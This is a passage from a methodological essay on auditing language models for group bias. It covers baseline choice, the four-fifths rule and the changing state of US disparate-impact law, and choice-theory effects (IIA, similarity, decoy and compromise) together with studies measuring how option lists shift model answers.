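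Taking the absolute value of a gap adds a further error. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) considered two groups that a model treats identically, with a true rate of 50% and samples of 500 and 2,000. Over many audits, the signed gap averages zero, but the absolute gap averages 1.99 points because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. The smaller group accounts for four-fifths of the variance in the signed gap. When the true gap is five points, taking the absolute value adds almost no error.

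This can distort a comparison between two versions of a model. If an update raises the true gap from zero to five points, the audit will report an average increase of only 3.05 points, because it overstated the old gap by about two points and the new one hardly at all. Ceross and Zhu showed that averaging ten such audits makes the estimate more stable but no closer to five. A shrinking absolute gap can also mean that the model now treats the better-off group worse, so they recommend publishing how each group's rate changed.

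In a matched-case audit, the auditor can prevent most of this by giving the baseline as many cases as any other group. Comparing decisions within each case also helps, because it removes differences between cases from the gap. In an audit of a company's real applicants, the auditor lacks this control, so the baseline's size deserves as much attention as its history.

### The official rules and their standing

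The four-fifths rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Four federal agencies adopted the guidelines in 1978, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against discrimination at work. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The rule therefore uses the group with the highest selection rate as the baseline and compares rates of selection rather than rejection.

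The ratio alone doesn't determine whether there is adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. When the numbers are too small, agencies can also consider results from a longer period. They usually examine the whole hiring process first, and its separate steps only if the whole shows an adverse impact. An audit of a language model that screens CVs measures one step, so a ratio of 0.75 for the model doesn't by itself mean that the employer's hiring process fails the rule.

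The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how these requirements could apply to AI hiring tools, but the agency removed it from its website in January 2025. Since then, the federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability, the doctrine that an employer can break the law through a practice that disproportionately harms a group, even unintentionally. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the doctrine as far as possible. The EEOC then decided to end investigations based on it, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explained in *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

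In June 2026 the Justice Department went further in an opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office starts from the premise that nearly every job requirement affects some group disproportionately. It argues that employers who fear liability for such effects will adjust their decisions by race, and that the government may not pressure them to do what the Constitution forbids it to do directly. The office would allow liability only where a practice suggests a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, although it accepts statistics as one kind of evidence for that.

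In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach by arguing that a screening device should measure what the job requires. She points out that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that not even the employer can explain. This is a serious problem for a test based on intent, because a model may mark down one group's CVs even when the recruiter has no discriminatory purpose.

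The rule still exists. The opinion lacks the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). As of July, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The agency has sent the rescission to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but doesn't appear to have published a final rule by early December. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations.

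Even a complete rescission would leave disparate-impact liability in the Civil Rights Act, so private plaintiffs and state agencies could still use it. The EEOC also proposes to stop requiring employers to keep hiring records by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, it would be harder to establish how human recruiters treated the same groups.

New York City's Local Law 144, which doesn't depend on the federal guidelines, requires an independent bias audit every year for automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions on hiring or promotion. The auditor divides each category's selection rate by that of the most selected category to get an impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median. The calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them. Employers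 must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

The city's rules let an auditor leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data if the summary gives the reason, the number of applicants in the category and their rate. If the four-group example also had a group V with 15 applicants, and the model selected 12 of them, V's rate of 80% would become the baseline. The ratios for W, X, Y and Z would fall to 0.75, 0.63, 0.60 and 0.50, all below four-fifths. Because V makes up only 1.5% of the applicants, the auditor could exclude it, and then only Z would fall below four-fifths. Excluding V is sensible here, but auditors should decide how to treat such groups before they see the rates.

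Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### How published audits chose

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a 60-year-old White man as their baseline. They asked Claude 2 for yes-or-no decisions in 70 situations, such as whether to grant a loan, and varied the person's age, sex and race. They measured each trait's effect on the log odds of a yes, which gives the same size of effect whether one counts approvals or refusals. Claude 2 treated women and non-White people more favourably than the baseline and people over 60 less favourably. A fixed baseline makes results easy to compare between models,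 but the conclusions about age depend on the baseline age. If it had been 100, most of the people over 60 would probably have appeared to be favoured.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used averages as the baseline instead in *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in six languages, to score universities, cities and travel destinations out of ten. In one case, GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University 7 points in English and 10 in Chinese. The model might score every university higher in Chinese, so this gap alone doesn't prove that Chinese prompts favour China. Liu and colleagues therefore subtracted each language's mean from its scores. A positive result means that a country did better than the average option in that language. The drawback is that a country whose own score stays the same will seem to fall if the others rise, because the adjusted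 scores in each language must average zero.

A second measure subtracts a country's mean score across all languages from its mean score in its own language. When GPT-4 used step-by-step reasoning, the difference was 0.52 points for China and −0.03 for Britain. Because the overall mean includes the local language, this measure understates the contrast between that language and the others. If the six languages have equal weight, China's mean score in Chinese was about 0.62 points above its average in the other five.

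The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues reports one direction of bias for each model, while Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, calculates one for each decision. The method replaces a candidate's group traits, and other features closely tied to them, with those of the privileged group and scores the application again. If the original score was lower, the replaced features counted against the candidate. On US census data, with high income standing in for selection, the average shift was +7.5 points for the privileged group and −8.0 for the disadvantaged group. This tested the method on a simple scoring model, so it provides little evidence about language models or real employers.

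Barach prefers a privileged baseline to the average candidate, arguing that with an average baseline, a decision that ignored group traits could still appear biased. The paper's own formula contradicts this:

Δ = Σ w_j (x_j − β_j)

Here w_j is the model's weight on trait j, x_j is the candidate's value and β_j is the baseline's. If the model ignores the traits, every weight is zero, so the shift Δ is zero for any baseline. The +7.5 is also puzzling, because replacing a privileged candidate's trait with the same trait should change nothing. The shift must come from the candidate's other traits or from a baseline other than the one Barach describes. A better argument against the average is that no real applicant is one-third female, and a complex model may respond strangely to such an input.

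### A rule for choosing

The baseline should be whatever follows "than" in the claim. For the claim that a model selects Black women less often than White men, the baseline is White men. For the claim that it selects Black women less often than other applicants, the baseline is all applicants except Black women. A claim that the model is more biased than human recruiters requires human decisions on the same cases. A claim that the model treats groups unequally needs no baseline.

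If a rule requires the best-treated group as the baseline, the auditor should also calculate how low the ratio would fall by chance if the model were impartial. If the claim doesn't specify a baseline, the group with the most answers is a reasonable default because it adds the least noise. The auditor should choose the baseline and the outcome before seeing the results, and publish the raw counts so that readers can calculate other measures.

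Publishing every pairwise gap, with its sign and margin of error, prevents the baseline from deciding the conclusion. Four groups have six pairs, and eleven countries have 55, which still fit in one table. A single column of gaps from one baseline lets readers work out the other gaps, but not their margins of error. These are the six for the screening model:

| Pair | Gap (points) | 95% margin | Margin adjusted for six comparisons |
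|---|---|---|---|
| W − X | +10 | ±10.4 | ±13.6 |
| W − Y | +12 | ±11.8 | ±15.5 |
| W − Z | +20 | ±13.6 | ±17.8 |
| X − Y | +2 | ±8.0 | ±10.5 |
| X − Z | +10 | ±10.4 | ±13.6 |
| Y − Z | +8 | ±11.8 | ±15.5 |

Only the gap between W and Z is larger than its adjusted margin, so the auditor can conclude that the model selects W more often than Z. The auditor can't tell from the data whether the model favours W or disfavours Z relative to everyone else, because X lies ten points from each and neither gap is distinguishable from chance.

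## Why a choice between two options can depend on a third

The screening model in that example judged each applicant separately, so a new baseline changed the arithmetic but not the model's decisions. In a direct-choice audit, the model reads the whole option list before it answers, so adding a group can change its answers. Suppose a model picks Japan over Italy in 60% of trials, and the auditor then adds Nigeria to the list. Both countries will probably lose some answers to Nigeria, but the ratio of Japan answers to Italy answers may not stay at three to two. Psychologists and economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly with people choosing between beers, buses and gambles.

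### Luce's rule

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that each option i has a fixed positive value v_i, and that the probability of choosing i from a list S is its share of the total value:

P(i from S) = v_i / Σ v_j, summed over every option j in S

The earlier formula for a model's choice between "A" and "B" is the two-option case, with v = exp(u/τ). Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the property that adding or removing a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. It follows from Luce's rule because the sums cancel:

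P(A from S) / P(B from S) = (v_A / Σ v_j) / (v_B / Σ v_j) = v_A / v_B

Under Luce's formula, if Japan has a value of 3 and Italy 2, the model picks Japan 60% of the time and Italy 40%. Adding Nigeria with a value of 5 changes the shares to 30% for Japan, 20% for Italy and 50% for Nigeria. Japan and Italy each lose half their share, so the odds between them are still three to two. Conversely, if the odds between any two options stay the same whatever else is on the list, and the chooser picks every option at least occasionally, then the choices follow Luce's formula. An auditor can then use each option's share of the full list as its value, and the formula will give the correct shares for every shorter list.

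*Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006), a review of research on human choice, distinguishes this property from a weaker one that concerns only order. If people choose A more often than B when each is paired with C, the weaker version requires them to choose A at least as often as B when each is paired with any other option. People violate even the weaker version, as a 1985 experiment showed. Participants chose between a sure amount and one of two gambles. Both gambles had an average payoff of zero, but one had a standard deviation of 5 cents and the other of 50 cents. When the alternative was a sure loss of one cent, participants took the low-risk gamble 75% of the time and the high-risk one 56%. When it was a sure gain of one cent, the order reversed, and they took the low-risk gamble 30% of the time and the high-risk one 50%.

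The likely reason is that a one-cent difference is easy to notice next to a 5-cent gamble and hard to notice next to a 50-cent one, so the second gamble's rate stays near 50% whatever the opponent. Something similar could happen in an audit that ranks countries by how often each beats Italy. If the model's answers are noisier for some countries than for others, using Nigeria as the common opponent could produce a different ranking.

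### Buses, records and near-duplicates

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection to Luce's rule in 1960. A music lover choosing between a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony and one of Debussy's quartet will probably take the Beethoven. Then the shop adds a second recording of the Eighth by the same orchestra under another conductor. The chance of choosing Beethoven is now split between two recordings, so the Debussy becomes the most likely choice.

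Economists usually illustrate this with a red bus and a blue bus. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give a numerical version. A traveller takes a bus over a train 60% of the time and doesn't care about the colour of the bus. When three buses of different colours are available, the traveller takes each bus 20% of the time and the train 40%. Luce's rule can't produce this pattern. With values of 3 for each bus and 2 for the train, the train's share would fall to 2/11, or 18%, even though the buses differ only in colour.

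The psychologist Amos Tversky called this the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the options that resemble it. In 1972 he proposed a theory called elimination by aspects to explain it. In this theory, the chooser picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this with other features until one option remains. A commuter who thinks first of convenience discards both buses and drives, while one who thinks first of the environment discards the car and then chooses between the buses. The second bus therefore takes its share from the first.

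There is good evidence that people depart from IIA in this way, including when they choose between people. In a 1971 study by Donald Rumelhart and James Greeno, participants chose which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour. In 46% of the possible triplets, their choices broke a rule mathematically equivalent to the weaker version of IIA, although some violations may be noise.

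Whether two options are duplicates depends on the chooser. Gul and colleagues point out that two buses of different colours are duplicates only for a traveller who doesn't care about colour, however alike the buses are physically. An auditor therefore can't tell from dictionary definitions whether a model treats two group labels as the same option.

### One white patient and two Black labels

Suppose an auditor asks a model whether a white patient or a Black patient should get the last hospital bed, and the model picks each one half the time. The auditor then adds a third option, "African American patient". Under Luce's rule, if the new label has the same value as "Black", each option gets a third of the answers.

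Under elimination by aspects, the result depends on how much the two labels have in common. For three options A, B and C, the formula is

P(A from {A, B, C}) = [u(a) + u(ab) × P(A from {A, B}) + u(ac) × P(A from {A, C})] / K

Here u(a) is the weight of the features that only A has, u(ab) is the weight of those it shares with B but not C, u(ac) is the weight of those it shares with C but not B, and K is the total weight of the features that can eliminate an option. A can win at once through a feature that only it has, or survive the first round with one rival and then beat that rival.

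Suppose the label "white" has features with a total weight of 1 that neither Black label has. The two Black labels share features with a total weight of s, and each also has features of its own with a total weight of 1 − s. Each Black label then ties with "white" in a pair, as it should, and the weights sum to K = 1 + s + 2(1 − s) = 3 − s. The white patient wins only when a "white" feature comes up first, which happens with probability 1/(3 − s).

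| Shared weight s | White | Black | African American | Two Black labels together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as Luce) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 27% | 27% | 55% |
| 1 (exact synonyms) | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The first row matches a result of Kohli and Jedidi (2015), who show that the standard statistical version of Luce's rule is a special case of elimination by aspects.

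The top and bottom rows suggest opposite headlines. From the top row, an auditor could report that the model gives the bed to Black patients twice as often as to white ones. From the bottom row, an auditor could report that the white patient is the model's first choice, with twice the share of any other option. Yet the model was even-handed between "white" and "Black" in both cases. The headlines also depend on whether the auditor adds the two Black labels together, since adding them in the bottom row gives a tie, as does keeping them separate in the top row. In the middle rows, both kinds of headline are true of the same answers. Real models may well fall there, as did the one that Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested with paraphrased options in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*

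Which row is impartial depends on what the options stand for. If they are three patients waiting for beds, a fair lottery gives each a one-third chance, and Black patients get two-thirds of the beds because two of the three patients are Black. A split of 50, 25 and 25 would then be biased against each Black patient. But if the question is which group should have priority, the two labels name largely the same people, and adding the second gives no reason to lower the share for "white". The prompt should make clear whether the options are individual patients or groups.

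A split of 50, 25 and 25 also doesn't prove that the list changed the model's preference in any particular case. Suppose the auditor uses 100 case descriptions, and the model firmly prefers the white patient in 50 of them and the Black patient in the other 50. When the synonym is added, the first 50 answers stay the same and the other 50 split evenly between the two Black labels. The pooled odds of "white" to "Black" rise from 1:1 to 2:1, even though the model's preference between the two patients is the same in every case. Rieskamp and colleagues describe the same mechanism in car markets, where a new cheap car takes buyers from the existing cheap car because buyers who care about comfort want neither. An auditor can check for this by comparing the odds within each case before pooling.

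### Decoys and the rule of regularity

The similarity effect violates IIA but not regularity, the weaker rule that adding an option can't increase the probability of choosing any option already on the list. In symbols, if every option on list S is also on the longer list T, then P(x from S) ≥ P(x from T) for any x on S. Luce's rule and elimination by aspects both satisfy regularity. So does any chooser whose values fluctuate at random, as long as those values don't depend on the list, because an option on the shorter list that is best on the longer one must also be best on the shorter one. Violating regularity is more serious than violating IIA because it suggests that the list has changed how the chooser values the options.

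In 1977, Luce wrote that no experiment had disconfirmed regularity. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) disconfirmed it by adding a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the others (the target) but not clearly worse than the remaining one (the competitor). In the study, 153 business students chose between products in six categories. In one beer question, the target cost $1.80 with a quality rating of 50, the competitor cost $2.60 with a rating of 70, and the decoy cost $1.80 with a rating of 40. Almost nobody chose the decoys, but across all the categories, the targets' share was 9.2 points higher on average when the decoy was present. This increase, called the attraction effect, appeared in 18 of 24 comparisons.

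The effect was much smaller when the same students answered twice. For 93 students who repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys, the targets' share was 56% with the decoys and 53% without them. Huber and colleagues suggest that many of these students repeated their earlier answers.

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, found larger changes among 372 students. When offered only two beers, 31% chose a $1.90 beer over a higher-rated $2.80 one. The cheaper beer's share rose to 43% when the list also included a $2.20 beer of the same quality as the $1.90 one, and fell to 19% when the third beer instead cost $3.10 and was no better than the $2.80 one. Simonson argued that a decoy gives people an easy reason for their choice. The effect was stronger among students who expected their classmates to evaluate their decisions, which supports this explanation.

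Researchers have also reported attraction effects in choices among job applicants and political candidates, which are closer to what auditors study. Suppose a model favours younger patients and must choose between a white patient aged 40 with a 60% chance of survival and a Black patient aged 55 with an 80% chance. Adding a third patient, aged 60 with an 80% chance, would introduce a decoy for the Black patient. Any resulting rise in how often the model chooses the Black patient would look like a racial preference. Swapping the race labels of the first two patients in half of the runs would separate the effect of race from that of the decoy.

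### The pull of the middle

Simonson also showed that an option tends to gain share when it is the middle option. Students chose among televisions that cost more the better their picture was. When the list included a $503 set, 51% chose the $350 set and 23% chose the $299 set. When it included a $146 set instead, 43% chose the $350 set and 48% chose the $299 set. The $299 set overtook the $350 set because it was now the compromise. Across eleven options in five product categories, being in the middle raised an option's share by an average of 17.5 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for nine of them.

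For two of the categories, the extra option was listed but unavailable, and the compromise effect still appeared. Students chose one calculator battery 66% of the time when it was in the middle and 40% when it wasn't. If language models behave similarly, mentioning a group in the prompt could change the answers about other groups, even if the model can't choose that group.

*Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) defines the compromise effect as the television example does, by comparing an option's share when the third option makes it the middle with its share when the third option makes it an extreme. The effect can occur without breaking regularity. The new option usually takes some share from its neighbour, so the middle option can gain relative to its old rival and still have a smaller share than it had in the pair.

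| Effect | Added option | Who gains relative to the other | Breaks IIA? | Breaks regularity? | Does elimination by aspects explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Near-duplicate of one option | The option it doesn't resemble | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attraction | Clearly worse than one option | The option that beats it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compromise | More extreme than one option | The option now in the middle | Yes | Not necessarily | No |

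The similarity and attraction effects work in opposite directions, which makes it hard to predict the effect of adding a group. If an auditor adds a third patient much like the second, the model may choose the second less often, or more often if the third is also plainly worse.

### Failures to replicate the attraction effect

The attraction effect is less general than the early experiments suggested. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued that the experiments relied on artificial descriptions, such as a price and a picture-quality score for a television, whereas shoppers in a store can look at the picture. They knew of only five studies that had found the effect with more realistic options, and they couldn't replicate any of them. The effect tended to disappear when people tasted a drink or saw a photo of a hotel room instead of reading a number.

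Later researchers have mostly tried to find where the effect does occur. Brendl and colleagues (2023), in *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, proposed that pictures could produce it if people perceive the relevant feature as an amount, such as length or brightness, rather than as a quality, such as colour or shape. Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, found the effect in choices between gambles, but it was smaller than earlier work had suggested and varied a lot between participants.

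These failures are strong evidence against relying on decoys to sell televisions. They are less reassuring for audits, because a prompt that lists each patient's age and chance of survival is the kind of stylised description that produced the effect in people. Models may or may not respond to it as people do.

### When a changed answer is a fault

The economist Amartya Sen rejected the view that it is always a mistake to let an irrelevant option affect a choice. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argued that the idea of judging consistency from choices alone is "essentially confused", because an observer also has to know the chooser's aims, values or norms.

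In one of Sen's examples, a guest is offered a tray with several pears and one apple. The guest takes a pear because it is impolite to take the last fruit of its kind, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. In another, a woman accepts an invitation to have coffee with a man she has just met, but goes home when he says she could also smoke marijuana with him, because of what she learns about him from the second offer. Luce and Howard Raiffa had published a similar case in 1957, about a diner who orders fish when the menu offers only steak and fish. The diner switches to steak after learning that the restaurant also serves frog's legs, because only good restaurants serve them and a good restaurant can be trusted to cook a steak well.

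Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, separate these examples into two types. The diner cares about the quality of the steak, and the woman cares about the character of the man. Neither of these depends on the list, which only gives them information. The guest cares about not taking the last apple, a concern that makes no sense without reference to the tray.

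An economist can try to make the guest's choices consistent by describing the options more fully. If "the last apple" and "one of two apples" are different options, the guest never reverses a preference. Bhattacharyya and colleagues develop a general method for doing this but conclude that it doesn't defeat Sen's argument, since nobody can tell which details belong in the description without knowing what the chooser cares about. An auditor who could redescribe the options freely could also make any set of answers look consistent.

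The distinction helps auditors because they can test the two types differently. Suppose a hiring model prefers a practical candidate to an academic one, but reverses this preference when a third candidate with a doctorate is added. The model may have inferred that the job requires research. The auditor can test this by stating the requirement in the two-candidate prompt. If the model then prefers the academic candidate, the information conveyed by the third candidate is a plausible explanation, and the original prompt was probably too vague. If it still prefers the practical candidate, the auditor has to look for another reason.

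When a model follows a norm that depends on who else is on the list, the auditor has to judge the norm as well as test for it. Suppose a model chooses a Black finalist when she is the only Black person on a list of three, but not when another finalist is also Black. It may be following a norm against passing over the only member of a group, much as a guest may follow a norm against taking the last apple. The auditor could describe this behaviour accurately and still object to it, because the finalist's chances would depend on the race of the other applicants. An employer's policy might allow this, or a legal duty might forbid it, and the auditor cannot use a consistency test to decide which norm should apply.

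The case for calling a reversal a fault is strongest when the added option is a synonym or an obviously inferior decoy that reveals nothing about the task. If a triage model reverses its priority between two patients because a third, healthier patient has arrived, the reversal needs a medical justification. If adding the relevant facts to the two-patient prompt doesn't reproduce the reversal, and no norm the hospital accepts explains it, the auditor can reasonably call it an error.

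## Testing whether the option list changes a model's answer

An auditor can test whether a model's answer depends on the option list by asking about the same two options with and without a third. Rajput and colleagues did this in October 2026 with Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. They tested text classification, such as sorting messages to a bank by topic, not choices between social groups. Their study is nevertheless the most careful test of its kind on a language model, and auditors can copy most of its design.

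### The Jev test

The researchers preregistered five hypotheses and made 299,463 calls to the model, at a total cost of $6.79. For each text, they took the correct label (A) and the wrong label that Jev found most plausible in a separate run (B). They asked Jev to choose between A and B, then asked again with one of five extra options:

- a label from an unrelated field
- a random label from the same dataset
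- the label most similar to A
- the label most similar to B
- a paraphrase of B

The outcome measure was the log-odds, L = ln(P(A)/P(B)), with 0.005 added to each probability to avoid dividing by zero. The shift, ΔL, is the log-odds with the extra option minus the log-odds without it, in nats. A shift of 1 nat multiplies or divides the odds by 2.72.

Jev often gives slightly different probabilities when the same call is repeated, so even an option with no effect would produce some apparent shift. To correct for this, the researchers ran every list twice and calculated

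y = ΔL² − (n₂² + n₃²)/2

where n₂ is the difference in L between the two runs of the two-option list, and n₃ is the same difference for the three-option list. If the noise in a single run has variance s₂² for the short list and s₃² for the long one, it adds s₂² + s₃² to the average of ΔL². The difference between two runs has twice the variance of one run, so half the sum of the squared differences removes the right amount. The square root of the average y is the root-mean-square (RMS) shift, which gives the typical size of the shift in either direction.

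The shifts come from texts where Jev gave both A and B at least a 5% chance. The ranges cover the two main datasets.

| Added option | RMS shift (nats) | Odds change by a factor of | A 50% share could become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated label | 0.20–0.23 | 1.22–1.26 | 55–56% |
| Random label | 0.20–0.21 | 1.22–1.23 | 55% |
| Similar to A | 0.26–0.31 | 1.30–1.36 | 56–58% |
| Similar to B | 0.24–0.32 | 1.27–1.38 | 56–58% |
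| Paraphrase of B | 0.43–0.52 | 1.54–1.68 | 61–63% |

The noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17 nats, and all ten shifts remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Even the unrelated label moved the odds, although Jev gave it at most 0.1% of the probability, so an auditor can't assume that an option has no effect just because the model almost never picks it. The effect on Jev's final answers was smaller. Across all the banking texts, adding a paraphrase changed the top answer in 15% of cases, while adding another kind of option changed it in 5% to 6%.

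A label similar to B took probability mainly from B, which raised the log-odds of A over B by 0.10 nats. This is the similarity effect. The result is weak evidence about the attraction effect, because a similar label isn't necessarily a worse one. The same label raised the log-odds by 0.18 nats when it came first on the list instead of last.

Adding a paraphrase of B to the option list tests Luce's rule against elimination by aspects. The correct label, A, started with 65.6% of the probability. Luce's rule predicts that this share will fall to about 49%, while elimination by aspects predicts no change. It fell only to 64.0%, much closer to elimination by aspects. But elimination by aspects also predicts that the two versions of B will split the remaining 36.0% equally, and the paraphrase got only 12.4%. Jev treated the paraphrase as a partial substitute for B. The odds of A against the original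 B rose from 1.9 to 2.7, while the odds of A against both versions together fell slightly, from 1.9 to 1.8.

The shift also grew with the length of the list. With unrelated labels as padding, it was 0.26 nats at 4 options, 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255, the last enough to turn an even split into 73% to 27%. Padding with labels from the same dataset produced a shift of 0.80 nats at 255 options. With 8 to 16 options, as in many country lists, the shift was 0.35 to 0.53 nats. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) also found that language models make worse choices from longer lists and favour the early options. Comparing the options in smaller groups and varying their order helped substantially.

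Rajput and colleagues tried to remove the option list's effect by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option. This worked, with no shift above 0.02 nats on lists of up to 128 options. However, choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than using the ordinary list. The questions didn't affect one another even when 128 shared a call, so the method doesn't cost much.

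The study has some weaknesses. It covers one version of one model, a language model drafted the paraphrases and checked the similar labels, and the preregistration and raw data are available only on request. The effects may also be larger in ordinary audits. When the researchers listed the options in the prompt of a small general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, as most direct-choice audits do, a single extra option moved the model's odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats.

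### List effects in other language models

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested two Llama 3 models as judges of chatbot answers. Each model judged answers A and B alongside a third answer, C, and then alongside a fourth, D. The researchers counted how often its preference between A and B reversed. When A and B came first on the list, this happened in 10.5% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.1% for the 70-billion-parameter model. When C or D came first, the rates were 17.0% and 13.5%. The study doesn't report how often a preference reverses when the same list is repeated, so some of these reversals may be noise. But the count also leaves out cases where the preference became stronger or weaker without reversing.

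The investment study by Buchanan and Foster measured the strength of preference directly. They added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than the other two, and measured how far the odds between the original two moved in twelve models. Their index converts to a typical shift of roughly 0.16 nats for Llama 3.1 8B, the most stable model, and 2.7 nats for Gemma 4 31B, the least stable. Both figures come from internal scores rather than counted answers, so sampling noise can't explain them. The ranking of the portfolios was fairly stable, and changes in the strength of preference could change a choice only when the model was close to indifferent.

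*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested for the similarity effect in four judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Each judge chose among three chatbot answers: two from closely related models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and one from an unrelated model. For comparison, the researchers replaced one of the related answers with an unrelated answer of similar strength. When they pooled all the prompts, including the second related answer raised the log-odds of the original unrelated answer over the first related answer by 0.10 nats. Within individual prompts, the average shift was only 0.03 nats and the interval included zero, though two judges showed a clear effect. Pooling therefore probably accounts for part of the larger figure.

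The comparison answer had to be of similar strength because averaging over positions doesn't remove all position effects. Suppose a model prefers A to B by 9 to 1 but picks a random position in a fifth of its answers. With two options, A gets 82% of the answers and B gets 18%, so the odds of A over B are 4.6 to 1. If the auditor adds a third option that the model picks only at random, A gets 78.7% and B gets 14.7%, and the odds rise to 5.4 to 1. The log odds shift by 0.16 nats even though the underlying preference hasn't changed. A more popular third option would push the odds the other way.

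Removing an option can also change the odds between the remaining ones. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about the importance of family. When the answer "not at all important", which had a low probability, is removed, the odds of "very important" to "not very important" fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

Strong preferences seem to persist when the list of options is longer. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) repeated a shopping experiment with three products instead of two, and all six models still strongly favoured the cheapest and the highest-rated products. Adding a third option is less likely to change an audit's conclusion if the model picks one group in 95% of answers than if it does so in 55%.

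### Larger models and step-by-step reasoning

The evidence that better models ignore irrelevant information is poor. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (September 2026) ran 140,000 trials across twelve models. In each trial, a model read a description of a shopping situation, such as buying a treat or making a routine purchase, and then chose between a standard product and a premium one. Every model chose the premium product more often when the description suggested pleasure than when it suggested practicality, and the average model did so more than twice as often. The option list was always the same two products, so this is evidence about the effect of surrounding text, not of added options.

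Sensitivity to the description didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. The largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest, while the two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smallest. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive on average than the largest Qwen model. Step-by-step reasoning, tested in the four Qwen models, didn't reduce sensitivity in any of them and increased it in two. The descriptions mattered most when a model had no clear preference without them, which is common in audits of group preferences.

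Buchanan and Foster's portfolio results do concern the option list, and they give no evidence that larger models are less affected by it. The typical shift rose from about 0.16 nats for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.48 for the 70B version, and from about 0.74 for Qwen 3 8B to 1.65 for the 14B version. Part of the increase may reflect stronger preferences, because the larger models' scores also differed more between good and bad portfolios. The models in that study and the judges that Bakshi and colleagues tested all answered with a single letter, so it remains open whether reasoning reduces list effects.

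### The missing test on social groups

No published audit of hiring, nationality or moral dilemmas appears to have added or removed a group and measured whether the odds between the other groups changed. Question-answering tests of stereotypes may include such an experiment. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight combinations of ethnicity and gender in 18 models, but the models either compared each CV with a neutral version of itself or scored it alone, so the other groups couldn't affect the answer.

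The closest experiment is by Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between two equally qualified candidates for six occupations, then added a third who was worse than one of them on both qualifications. Adding this decoy made both models more likely to choose the similar but better candidate, except when GPT-4 was choosing a mechanical engineer. A detailed warning about the effect didn't reliably help.

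They then varied the candidates' gender. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped a candidate only when the two had the same gender, and a male decoy made the model less likely to choose the better-qualified woman in two of the six occupations. GPT-4 showed no consistent pattern. The GPT-3.5 result is direct evidence that a third candidate's gender can affect a choice between a man and a woman. However, both models are now obsolete, and six occupations are too few to show how general the effect is.

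List effects probably also occur in audits of group preferences, since they appear in tasks as different as sorting messages, picking portfolios and hiring nurses. Auditors can't infer the size of the effects from those tasks, so they have to measure it. Models are often nearly indifferent between groups, which makes their choices easier to change. But developers also train models to treat groups equally, and nobody knows how a model trained this way responds when another group is added to the list.

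### The add-an-option test

The following test adapts the Jev design to a direct-choice audit. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model would rather save 10 people from Japan or 10 from Italy.

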